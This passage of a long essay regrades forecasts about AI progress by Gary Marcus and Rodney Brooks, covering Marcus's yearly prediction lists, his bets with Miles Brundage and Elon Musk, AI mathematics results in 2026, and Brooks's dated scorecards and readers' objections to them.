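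One commenter in the thread found that reasoning models failed in much the same ways as other models and about as often, and suspected that OpenAI had released them to distract investors from its lack of a better base model. Another pointed out that the o3 released in 2025 was not the same model OpenAI had tested in December 2024, so outsiders could judge the earlier one only by its scores. The second commenter still thought that 2024's total progress probably matched the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and suggested a mark between 0 and 0.2. Habryka agreed that 0.2 would be reasonable.

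The original text fits Habryka's reading better. As one commenter argued, if Marcus had meant only GPT-5, he could have written "no GPT-5 or disappointing GPT-5" and left out the words about a massive advance. Marcus also focused on what models could do in *Happy 1st Birthday, GPT-4*, written the same month, where he suggested that AI "might be reaching a plateau in terms of sheer capability" and stressed that nobody had decisively beaten GPT-4. A test based on the name would also make the grade depend on OpenAI's marketing, since calling o1 "GPT-5" could have turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

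Still, a zero ignores the part that came true. The commenter who made the point about names leaned towards giving the massive advance more weight, but wouldn't have called it unreasonable to give half credit for a compound prediction. Half credit seems the best mark, particularly because the market odds show that the part about GPT-5 was not an easy call.

### What the markets expected

In January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76 percent chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 before 2025. Someone in the thread looked this up after Habryka said he didn't believe anyone in late 2023 expected GPT-5 within a few months, and that even the end of 2024 would have been an aggressive forecast. Habryka had a sensible reason for the second claim, since GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3, and another gap of that length would have put GPT-5 around the end of 2025.

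Habryka was closer to the truth about late 2023. The odds of a release or announcement that year never rose above 13 percent and were between 2 and 7 percent in its last three months. At the start of 2024, the median forecast was September, so "imminent" overstates what most forecasters believed. Forecasters as a group already put about a quarter of the probability on outcomes that fit Marcus's prediction. The press did encourage high hopes. The market question *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 this summer (2024) as BusinessInsider claims?* quotes a chief executive who had seen a version and called it "materially better". It also quotes a source who said OpenAI was still training it and had no fixed date for finishing the safety tests.

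Overall, the 76 percent helps Marcus, because he predicted something that traders thought unlikely and it happened. But it helps him less than it seems to. He would also have counted a disappointing GPT-5 as a success, so his prediction had a better than 24 percent chance of coming true. The figure also has no bearing on Habryka's main objection, since the traders were betting on whether GPT-5 would be released, not on whether some other model would be a massive advance.

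The odds of a release before January fell during the year. In May, according to another commenter, the median forecast was for December. By September, traders on *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* put the chance at 23 percent. Marcus made his prediction in March, so he deserves credit for being early.

Commenters also disagreed about whether OpenAI had intended GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025, to be GPT-5. One believed it had, and that OpenAI had nearly released the model in December. Another doubted this because GPT-4.5 was about a tenfold increase in scale over GPT-4, while earlier whole-number steps had been about a hundredfold. Many people found the model disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If OpenAI had released it in December as GPT-5, the second half of Marcus's parenthesis would have covered it.

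Marcus therefore seems to have been right that the next, much larger model would not transform the field in 2024, but wrong that nothing else would. One commenter suggested a version of the prediction that would have separated these claims, which was that no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 through more pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The commenter thought this would have been fairly clearly correct, but also uncontroversial among people who followed the growth in computing power. They expected roughly the equivalent of "GPT-4.65" by the end of the year.

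### Trying AI and adopting it

The other full point of disagreement is over "modest lasting corporate adoption". Habryka marked it "extremely false", arguing that every corporation in the world was trying to build AI into its products, including those in slow-moving industries. He couldn't imagine faster adoption, and couldn't think of any technology for which the prediction would be false if it was true for AI.

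Marcus answered that many companies had tried AI but that "proofs of concept are not adoption". He mentioned articles and surveys about companies that had not earned the return they expected. robo agreed that the prediction was true, and said that even Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who is enthusiastic about AI, had struggled to get the models to do useful work for him.

The prediction is hard to grade largely because of the word "lasting", since nobody can tell at the end of a year whether that year's adoption will last. The grammar is also ambiguous. Habryka took the phrase to mean that adoption would be modest and would last. He accepted that Marcus might have meant that only a modest amount of the adoption would last, and thought there was a better case for this, though still a weak one. He also agreed that a grader would have to wait a year or two to judge whether the adoption had lasted.

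One commenter suggested how the right data could help a grader judge lasting adoption. A company might try out robots in part of a warehouse in the first quarter, extend them to most of the building by the third, and then start installing them in a second warehouse and announce plans for many more. A grader could fairly call that lasting adoption within the year, but not a small trial that was still running in December. Habryka agreed in principle but knew of no data that would show this clearly for AI.

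Other commenters offered evidence of fast growth. One quoted surveys in which the share of American firms using AI grew at an annual rate of 73 or 78 percent, though the rate was only 38 percent in a survey by the American Bar Association. Adoption could grow at these rates and still be modest if it started low. The same commenter quoted a more relevant finding from the consultancy Bain, that the average number of AI uses in production had doubled between October 2023 and December 2024. That is evidence that companies were not only running trials, although the average could have risen from just one use per company to two.

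The original text supports Marcus on the meaning of "adoption". In his essay that March, he wrote that "putting LLMs into production is hard" and that most work so far had been preliminary. He was clearly thinking about working systems, which a company trying to build AI into its products may not have. Habryka's main evidence was about companies' attempts, so it doesn't justify a zero.

But Marcus had little evidence for giving himself full marks either. In his review he wrote that adoption was "far more limited than most people expected", which doesn't mean it was modest. If people expected a revolution, adoption could fall well short of that and still be large. He didn't say how much adoption would be too much to count as modest, and the evidence in the thread doesn't provide a figure. The fairest resolution at the end of 2024 was that nobody could judge the prediction yet.

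### Whose profits

"Modest profits, split 7-10 ways" accounts for another 0.9 points. Habryka found that profits across the whole industry were extremely high. Nvidia, which makes the chips, was earning more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on operations. He thought that anyone who had followed Marcus's prediction as investment advice would have fared very badly. He still gave the prediction 0.1 because the leading AI developers were spending more than they earned.

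Marcus replied that Habryka was "inventing" his own definition of profits. A commenter who was otherwise critical of Marcus agreed, saying that he had clearly not meant the people "selling the shovels" in a gold rush.

Marcus mentioned the exception for chip makers only in his review the following January, but the wording of the tweet shows that he did not change the prediction afterward. The phrase "7-10 ways" matches the number of GPT-4-level models in his first prediction, and so refers to the companies that build them. In his March essay he had also written that profitability was in question because big models cost so much to train, and had warned of licensing and legal costs, all of which fall on a company like OpenAI rather than on Nvidia.

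His reading, however, conflicts with his own defense of the grade. In the review he said that total profits were "modest at best" and that most of the companies had lost money so far, but companies that are losing money have no profits, modest or otherwise, to split seven to ten ways. Habryka added that what money there was went mainly to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, which is fewer than seven companies.

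Habryka's grade isn't quite consistent either. He took the opposite of the prediction to be that companies investing heavily in AI would see either very high or very low returns. If the leading developers were losing money, that fits the opposite and should have counted against Marcus, but Habryka gave him the tenth of a point for it.

Half a point would be a reasonable grade for this prediction. Marcus was loosely right that nobody was making much profit from selling access to language models, but he was wrong about how the profits would be divided, because there were hardly any.

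### Moats, prices and hallucinations

Habryka graded the moat prediction only 0.2 points lower than Marcus did. He deducted the points because the leading AI companies had stayed the same for years and, in his view, had all fended off competitors. If moats were weak, he would have expected newcomers to displace some of them.

Willison's articles contain some evidence against this. Inflection released a model close to GPT-4's level on 7 March 2024, and two weeks later Microsoft had more or less acquired the company. Marcus counted at least three such near-acquisitions, which brought investors relatively little profit. In his March essay, he had explained the lack of a moat by saying that OpenAI "was here first" but that many others seemed to be catching up. Seventeen other organisations had a model that ranked above the original GPT-4 by December. Marcus was right in the sense he had in mind,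 and there is a good case for giving him the full point.

lhl gave only half, because a company still needed a great deal of money, computing power and access to customers to stay among the leaders. That is a fair description of what protected OpenAI and Google from a small start-up, but it does less to protect them from each other.

Habryka accepted "price wars" as true enough, but noted that Marcus's prediction was too vague to really judge. lhl gave it half a point. A million tokens, mixed between input and output, cost $37.50 when GPT-4 came out and $4.40 with GPT-4o by the end of 2024. But lhl saw a price war only in China and among companies that run openly available models. Elsewhere, prices had fallen in regular steps, and the most capable models were still expensive, with o1-preview at $26.25. A commenter in Habryka's thread thought the prediction was false because a ChatGPT subscription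 still cost $20 a month, as it had in 2023. Another replied that $20 now bought something wildly different. Habryka's mark is easier to defend than the first commenter's, because Willison found that input to GPT-4o cost a twelfth as much as input to GPT-4, and he named competition as one of the two causes, along with greater efficiency.

Nobody disputed that hallucinations remained unsolved. In December, Google Search described a nonexistent film called "Encanto 2" after summarising an invented listing from a fan fiction site.

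lhl marked four of the predictions and gave them a total of 2. Habryka's marks for the same four add up to 2.15, but the two graders gave the same mark only to "no massive advance". lhl gave a higher mark to the prediction about the number of models, and Habryka gave higher marks to those about prices and moats.

Grading each prediction on the reading that its original text best supports gives Marcus 0.35 for the number of models, half a point each for the massive advance and the profits, and a full point each for prices, moats and hallucinations. That totals 4.35 out of 6, with adoption left ungraded. Depending on how adoption turned out, his score out of 7 would be between 4.35 and 5.35, which is higher than Habryka's best guess and well below the full marks Marcus gave himself.

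## Gary Marcus's 2025 list and his bets on fixed tasks

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. A year later, he counted 16 of the 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct, but he did not say which one had failed or how many of the other eight were correct.

| | "High confidence" prediction for 2025 | What decides it | Disputed at the time? |
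|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as flexible and capable as a person | The definition of AGI | Yes |
| 2 | No single system solves more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage | A number | Yes |
| 3 | Profits from AI models stay modest or nonexistent, chip makers excepted | "Modest" | A little |
| 4 | The US has very little regulation protecting consumers from generative AI, and much of the world looks to Europe | "Very little", "increasingly" | A little |
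| 5 | AI safety institutes give advice but have little power to stop dangerous models | Public record | No |
| 6 | Unreliability continues to haunt generative AI | "Haunt" | A little |
| 7 | So do hallucinations | "Haunt" | A little |
| 8 | So do reasoning errors | "Haunt" | Yes |
| 9 | AI agents are endlessly hyped but far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses | "Far from reliable" | Yes |
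| 10 | No humanoid robot comes close to Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons* | "Remotely" | A little |
| 11 | OpenAI previews products months or years before they are widely available | Public record | No |
| 12 | AI replaces few if any radiologists | "Few" | A little |
| 13 | Driverless cars stay in a modest number of cities, mainly Western and mainly in good weather | "Modest" | A little |
| 14 | Copyright lawsuits continue | Public record | No |
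| 15 | Power use rises and remains a major problem, and few companies disclose theirs | "Few", "major" | No |
| 16 | AI replaces less than 10 percent of the workforce, probably less than 5 | A number | A little |
| 17 | "All three predictions" he made an hour before OpenAI announced o3 | Three claims counted as one | Depends on the claim |

Only two of Marcus's seventeen predictions for 2025 contain a number, and a grader could settle three more from public records without much argument. Most of the others leave the grader to set the threshold. Marcus had learned from the year before, though, and wrote the exception for chip makers into the prediction about profits so that nobody could accuse him of adding it later.

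In nine of the predictions, Marcus says that something will "continue". Such forecasts usually come true, and they deserve much credit only if informed people expected a change. The items also overlap. Four of them, on unreliability, hallucinations, reasoning errors and undependable agents, are much the same bet. Merging them would barely change the percentage, from 16 out of 17 to 13 out of 14, but it shows that Marcus took fewer than 17 separate risks.

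It's hard to check how strictly Marcus graded himself without knowing which prediction he marked as a miss. The prediction about regulation could have failed on its second half alone, and the seventeenth could have failed on any of its three parts. He may have marked one of these as the miss, or a different prediction.

Leaving out the medium and low confidence predictions also helped his total, although he had sorted them in advance and was entitled to report the groups separately. One of the omitted predictions was that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. In his review he wrote that valuations "may go up before they fall", so by his own account they had probably not started to fall yet. But he could have argued that he was right about another, a low confidence prediction that there might be no "GPT-5 level" model in 2025. He had defined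 this as a huge improvement across the board "as judged by community consensus", which is a much better test than whether OpenAI calls a product GPT-5.

### Outside verdicts on the 2025 list

Jessica Taylor graded one of the seventeen predictions, the one about the Brundage tasks, in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts by many people. She marked it "Correct". She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but not four of the ten, and Marcus would have been right even if it had passed four. This was one of his riskier predictions. The market odds collected in *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gave a 28 percent chance that some AI would solve more than four in 2025.

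Taylor found that most of the predictions she checked about 2025 had overestimated AI, though she warned that people who make bold short-term forecasts tend to be those who expect a lot from AI. One prediction she marked false was that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. Her findings therefore support Marcus's general outlook for that year, but not his score of sixteen.

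Habryka's inversion test gives some idea of how the contested items would be graded. The marks here illustrate the test and are not published grades.

Marcus's first prediction was that AGI would not arrive in 2025. Elon Musk had predicted that it would. Asked in May 2024 how long AGI would take, he answered "Next year", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). Taylor marked a similar forecast by Musk "mostly false" and added that the uneven abilities of current models made it difficult to evaluate. Marcus gets the full point, but this wasn't a difficult prediction. The same page of market odds gave only a 10 percent chance that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would be right about AGI by the end of the year.

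The opposite of Marcus's prediction about agents is that they became reliable at some broad kind of work, and the best candidate is programming. Epoch AI reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, finished the year at 81 percent, while the median forecaster had expected 88. Forecasters were too pessimistic about Cybench, a cybersecurity test. A system that fails one programming task in five still needs someone to check its work. But programming is not a "very narrow" use, so 0.7 seems fairer than a full point.

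The test doesn't settle the prediction about reasoning errors, because the result depends on how its opposite is defined. Marcus was right if the opposite is that such errors stopped being a problem, but he may have been wrong if it is that they became much rarer. Taylor had predicted in 2023 that by 2025 models would still fail something close to a particular word puzzle that was easy for people. She marked herself wrong and said she had underestimated reasoning models. Marcus's prediction was true but wasn't very informative, since errors can become much rarer and still "haunt" a product.

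Scott Alexander had made a checkable forecast on the same issue, recorded in the wiki entry *Gary Marcus*. He gave a 30 percent chance that Marcus could still find three fairly normal situations in which, more than half the time, the best language models make ridiculous errors that a human teenager wouldn't make.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has also made predictions with much more definite terms. On 30 December 2024 he agreed to a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October and expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027. They would expect ordinary adults to manage the first four. The next two require human experts, and the last four would stretch the most proficient people alive.

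| | Task | Also in the 2029 offer to Musk? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions and answer questions about it | Yes |
| 2 | Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Yes |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of *New York Times* quality, without obvious hallucinations | No |
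| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | No |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | No |
| 6 | Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert | Yes |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction with little or no human involvement | No |
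| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms | No |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms | No |
| 10 | Convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Yes |

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one Brundage chooses. Both promised to donate their own amount whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charity. Someone taking Brundage's side for money at those odds would need to be at least 91 percent confident of winning to expect a profit. The 54 people who forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 percent chance of winning.

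Eight out of ten is a demanding threshold because three of the tasks call for prizewinning work, and Brundage loses if AI fails more than two. Even if AI completes the other seven tasks, it must still produce a Pulitzer-calibre body of writing, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. One reader told Marcus that the three tasks were "verging on 'super' intelligence" and that he had probably got a good deal. Another thought the books and screenplays could be feasible.

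Alexander also thought Brundage had let Marcus off "too easily". He said that Marcus's public statements make modern AI sound like mostly hype, while the bet requires AI to match some of the greatest human achievements. He worried that AI could make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but fall just short of a Pulitzer-quality book, and Marcus would still claim victory over the optimists. Missing only the book would not win Marcus the bet, since nine successes would be enough for Brundage. But Alexander's general point is right. A win for Marcus would show that AI had not reached a very high standard by 2027, and would be little evidence that it was mostly hype. Marcus and Brundage themselves described eight successes as strong evidence of AGI, not just of progress.

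The two men will agree on a panel of judges, who may consult anyone, take months to decide and consider how general the systems are. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, though developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree. The judges are also supposed to consider what is feasible, not only what somebody has done. If no company has bothered to build a system for obituaries, they are to consider whether one could do the job at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task.

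Marcus and Brundage later made the mathematics task easier. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, raised concerns about it with Ernest Davis, who had first proposed it. Under the new terms, a system must convert all the proofs in a set of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results that are in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or that the system can trace back to those libraries within a fixed number of extra pages. Marcus and Brundage listed that number as "TBA".

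### The offer to Elon Musk

Four of the ten tasks came from a $100,000 bet that Marcus offered Musk in 2022, after Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to understand a film, understand a novel, work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write the 10,000-line program or convert the proofs. Musk would win if AI could do three of the five.

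Within about a week, others had raised the pool to $500,000, starting with the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) accused Musk of misleading the public about how far AI still had to go. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said he was happy with Marcus's definition of AGI, but Musk never replied.

In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do the three tasks. This is consistent with his original letter, where he wrote that one or two successes would not establish "the general part" of AGI. The change could look like moving the goalposts, because it makes the test harder and came two years after the offer, but he labelled and dated it, and nobody had taken the bet. Anyone who grades the five predictions separately should ignore the single-system requirement, because each prediction refers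 only to what "AI" will be unable to do.

Forecasters on Metaculus expected Marcus to lose on these terms. They gave a 96 percent chance that more than two of the five achievements would happen before 2030, with 99 percent for the novel and 90 percent for the proofs. Traders on another market gave a 68 percent chance that he would be accurate on at least half of his predictions for 2029. The 96 and 68 percent figures are hard to reconcile if both refer to these five tasks.

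Metaculus forecasts therefore favoured Marcus for 2027 and his opponents for 2029, although the lists share four tasks. The two extra years explain some of the difference, but the thresholds also matter, because AI could meet the 2029 test without producing prize-worthy writing or working in a kitchen.

### Where the tasks stood in late 2026

On 31 August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Two days later, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He said he had twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars on such forecasts and had received no reply.

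Marcus didn't go through the tasks one by one. He mentioned Pulitzer-worthy writing, and said smart people can usually avoid making things up while machines still struggle to. He may be right that nobody has shown a system passing each task to a panel's satisfaction. But the bet is about what AI could do with a reasonable budget, and by that standard "approximately zero" is hard to defend for the tenth task.

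Six days after his post, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Headlines and inside stories* (Schneider, 2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents explored different approaches in parallel. OpenAI then had the proof formalised and checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. That proof also relied on Lean and is 250,000 pages long.

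Systems that can do this can very probably translate 20 ordinary papers into Lean. The remaining work is mostly administrative. Somebody has to choose the papers and set the number of extra pages, and the system has to get all 20 right. The judges would also need to check that each formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, because Lean can confirm a correct proof of a slightly different statement. Marcus did not revisit his count of the tasks when he wrote about the Riemann hypothesis that November.

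The same results are relevant to the ninth task, where Marcus has better arguments. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the AI for months. If so, the proof fails the condition of "little or no human involvement". The Navier–Stokes proof comes closer to meeting it.

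The discovery must also shift a paradigm. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge before Alpöge and Claude settled it in July, told Fortune (2026) that people could check the result but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, went much further and called OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". In 1979 they and Alan Perlis had argued that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after mathematicians read it, criticise it and absorb it into their work. On that view, hundreds of unread proofs have not shifted anything yet, even if every one is correct. The judges would also have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a "scientific discovery".

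AI agents now write programs far longer than 10,000 lines, so length is no longer the obstacle in the programming task. But Marcus and Brundage also asked for the code to be reliably "bug-free", which expert programmers rarely achieve in a program of this size. Since they described the task as one for human experts, the sensible test is whether the AI's code has as few bugs as an expert's, though Marcus could hold Brundage to the literal wording.

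Hallucinations matter most for the obituaries and legal briefs. The obituary task forbids only "obvious" hallucinations, the brief task forbids inventing any cases, and neither sets the number of documents a system must write. A legal AI system that checks every citation against a database might pass, because the bet allows some adaptation to the task. Taylor's "perhaps" is the only outside assessment here that directly addresses the film and novel tasks, and it dates from the end of 2025, before much of the recent progress. The result of the video game task will depend on which games the judges choose.

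Brundage could therefore plausibly win the first six tasks and the tenth by the end of 2027 and still need one more. The outcome may then depend on whether the judges count mathematics as science, or on how they rate screenplays.

Marcus's position on 2029 looks weaker. If the proofs are within reach, AI needs to complete only two of the film, novel and program tasks, and it has three more years to do so. His prediction about the cook seems the safest of the five. In the September post he quoted Rodney Brooks as saying that no deployed humanoid robot was "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human".

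Litt's own bet came out of a discussion in March 2025, when he set out to challenge predictions about AI that he considered overblown. Taylor's collection records Tamay Besiroglu's account of the terms, which were that within five years AI would be able to produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for no more than $100,000 each. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded, years before the deadline. Litt could concede quickly because his bet covered one clear ability, whereas Marcus's combines ten, so he can lose on several without having to concede.

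Alexander once defended Marcus against the opposite kind of unfairness. He argued that if people predict 50 enormous advances and only one happens, Marcus should be counted as right, but everyone will point to the one that happened and say he looks foolish. A fixed list protects Marcus from this because a spectacular result in mathematics counts for only one or two tasks.

### Credit for symbolic AI

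Marcus now counts Lean as an example of the symbolic AI he has long wanted to combine with language models. In his post on the Riemann hypothesis, he called it a "special-purpose symbolic AI solving system" and said the proof had depended heavily on it and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics built by hundreds or perhaps thousands of people. He concluded that the achievement might not carry over to fields such as medicine, biology or business, where no computer can check an answer so strictly. He compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but did not generalise to much else.

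Marcus added that he had predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help more with mathematics than with other domains. His list for 2025 shows that he had made a similar argument beforehand. One of its two low-confidence predictions was that new models might be "quite good" at tasks for which developers can create high-quality synthetic data, but only slightly better than GPT-4 elsewhere. He also predicted with medium confidence that "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods, would become much more prominent.

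It is less clear how much credit Lean deserves. Lean can reject a faulty step, and its built-in tools can fill in some routine ones, but the idea for a 250,000-page proof came mostly from the language model and Alpöge. Calling Lean a "solving system" overstates its role. The language model also converts proofs from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean, which is exactly what Marcus predicted AI would be unable to do in 2029. So the same results can support his forecast about hybrid systems and count heavily against his forecast about proofs.

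Marcus was more careful in October. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), he complained that OpenAI had not explained its procedure or reported how often it failed. Outsiders could not tell whether the model had written each proof in one attempt and then checked it in Lean, or had alternated between writing and checking. He said the system could be a real step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with "no generality whatsoever". This was a fair response, and it suggests testing the same model without access to Lean. If the model found nearly as many correct proofs, the symbolic part would deserve little credit for the discoveries. If its success rate collapsed, Marcus's case would be much stronger.

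Marcus's original claim also covered more than mathematics. In 2022 he put the chance of reaching AGI without some form of symbol manipulation at 20 percent, while Alexander put it at 66 percent. A language model that does mathematics with a proof checker such as Lean is consistent with both forecasts, since neither man denied that such tools could be useful. To count it as evidence for his side, Marcus would need to show that models fail in the many areas that have no equivalent of Lean.

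About five years before the Jacobian result, Christian Szegedy, whom Marcus calls a pioneer of AI mathematics, warned that AI would become a "supermathematician". The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that the result showed language models had the potential to become one eventually. Marcus quotes Szegedy's remark that Alpöge had "made all the right (life) choices at the right time", which supports Marcus's point about human guidance. But Szegedy's forecast for mathematics has still held up better than Marcus's prediction about proofs.

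## Rodney Brooks's yearly scorecards and his readers' objections

Brooks attached a year to nearly everything he predicted, so his record ought to be easier to check than Marcus's. *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) uses three kinds of date. "NET" (no earlier than) means something won't happen before the year he names. "BY" means it will have happened by then. "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means not before 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which give a window.

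Each January, Brooks colours the dates in his tables and adds comments on what happened. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) wrote that he had never changed the tables' wording or dates, but he seems to have changed at least one date. His original post predicted the first restricted driverless taxi service no earlier than 2022, and his later tables have 2021. The change makes the prediction slightly easier to get right, so an auditor should work from the original.

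In January 2025 Brooks added a category he calls "hemming and hawing". It covers cases where something seems to have happened much sooner than he predicted, but in his view isn't what people had been promised. He mostly uses it for machines that appear to work alone but have hidden human help.

In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. Most of his dates are NET ("no earlier than") dates, which can fail only if the event comes early, so being too optimistic does not make those predictions wrong. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5 percent. Brooks now calls that date far too optimistic but still counts the prediction as accurate. In 2018 he told a commenter that his only worry was having used too many BY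 dates.

Brooks does deserve credit for his predictions about electric cars. One reader of the original post bet that they would make up half of new US car sales by 2030, and Brooks remembers others taking offence at his pessimism.

### How the press reported the scorecards

Newspapers and technology sites mostly repeated Brooks's grades with approval, and none appears to have regraded his predictions. The columnist Michael Hiltzik, in the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), presented him as the person to put the hype "in perspective". Tao of Mac (2025), a technology blog, called the next scorecard "a refreshing dose of reality" but didn't examine its grades. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who writes a blog on innovation, wrote separate posts on Brooks's views on robots and on self-driving cars. A column on ArcaMax said Brooks was "nothing like a Luddite" and listed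 the robot companies he had helped to found. That experience is a good reason to take his forecasts seriously, but it doesn't show whether they came true.

In January 2023, Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones* listed several of his predictions about space tourism and concluded, "All those deadlines have passed, making the predictions accurate." But a grader also has to check that the predicted events didn't happen before the deadlines. One of the predictions also had a second deadline, which had not yet passed. Brooks had written that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week BY 2026, which Slashdot softened to "perhaps by 2026". In summer 2026 Brooks conceded that this wouldn't happen.

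Hiltzik's column also shows how quickly the evidence can change. He wrote that skeptics had felt vindicated when the authorities ordered driverless taxis off the streets. Those taxis belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, kept operating and gave four million rides in 2024.

### The objections on Hacker News

The outside grading came from readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a thread about that year's scorecard, the user sashank_1509 argued that Brooks's standard for a self-driving car was so loosely defined that any Waymo would fail it. Even if Waymo needed human help only once every 1,000 miles, he wrote, Brooks could multiply that rate by all the miles Americans drive and announce billions of interventions. He added that Brooks might also object if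 the car didn't stop exactly where he wanted. Brooks had already made that objection in his comment on the prediction about taxis.

Gwern, who judged Alexander's image bet, called Brooks's complaints about Waymo "absurd to the point of dishonesty". Brooks had described vandals attacking one of the cars and a summer when the cars honked at each other in their car park, neither of which has much to do with whether a car can drive itself. Another user, coderintherye, accused Brooks of moving the goalposts.

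In the main reply, mvdtnz wrote that if humans are operating the cars, "they simply are not self driving by any sensible definition". A user called munchler answered that, by the same logic, a car that keeps itself in its lane is not human-driven. The term "self-driving" therefore needs a threshold for how much human help is allowed, and Brooks has never given one.

rexreed had a different complaint, which was that NET dates are hard to get wrong. Someone who says flying cars won't be in widespread use before 2025 can mark himself right in 2026 and has told nobody anything. Another user, Denzel, answered that Brooks was responding to company executives who had promised much earlier dates. This is a good defence of the predictions about self-driving. Brooks keeps a list of twenty forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had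 come true, even late. But executives with something to sell are an easy baseline to beat, and Brooks chose the list. To find out how bold he was, a grader would need to know what disinterested forecasters expected in January 2018.

In the comments on the original post, someone involved with the forecasting site Metaculus asked Brooks what probabilities he would put on his dates and suggested turning some of them into questions there. Brooks replied that he was "100% sure" that nothing would happen before its NET date, and that this would make him easy to score. Even one clear miss would refute that claim of certainty. Seven years later, qznc opened the Hacker News thread by saying that anyone who wants a credible scorecard should put it on a third-party platform. Using one would have meant agreeing on a definition of "driverless" before anyone knew which definition would help Brooks.

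sashank_1509 also disputed Brooks's claim to have foreseen the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning", which he had dated NET 2023 and BY 2027. Brooks counts large language models, but they are a form of deep learning. His comments from 2018 help him here. When a reader objected that deep learning wasn't going away, Brooks agreed, and explained that he expected a new "poster child" to take over the hype. He had also written that researchers would already have published papers on the next big thing, and the paper that introduced the transformer had come out in June 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date. Partial credit seems right, since his explanation fits what happened and the wording in his table doesn't.

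In the following year's thread, *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, started by calvinfo, a sharper critic named bhelkey accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and gave a second example besides Waymo. Brooks had predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around just about any US home. In his review he excluded small four-legged robots, saying they are unsafe near children and can only scramble about. As bhelkey pointed out, the prediction doesn't mention safety or usefulness.

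LeifCarrotson replied that these robots charge through clutter rather than navigate around it. bhelkey said he would have agreed if Brooks had given that reason. Both were right, and the grade probably stands, but the argument supporting it came from a reader rather than Brooks.

The original wording can also settle a dispute in Brooks's favour. Someone in the same thread thought his prediction that nobody could buy a flying car before 2036 was about to fail, because the company Alef had started manufacturing one. But in 2018 Brooks had defined a flying car as one that can go anywhere an ordinary car can. Another reader quoted Alef's plan to certify its vehicle for only about 25 miles an hour on public roads, which would rule out motorways.

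### The taxi service that came eight years early

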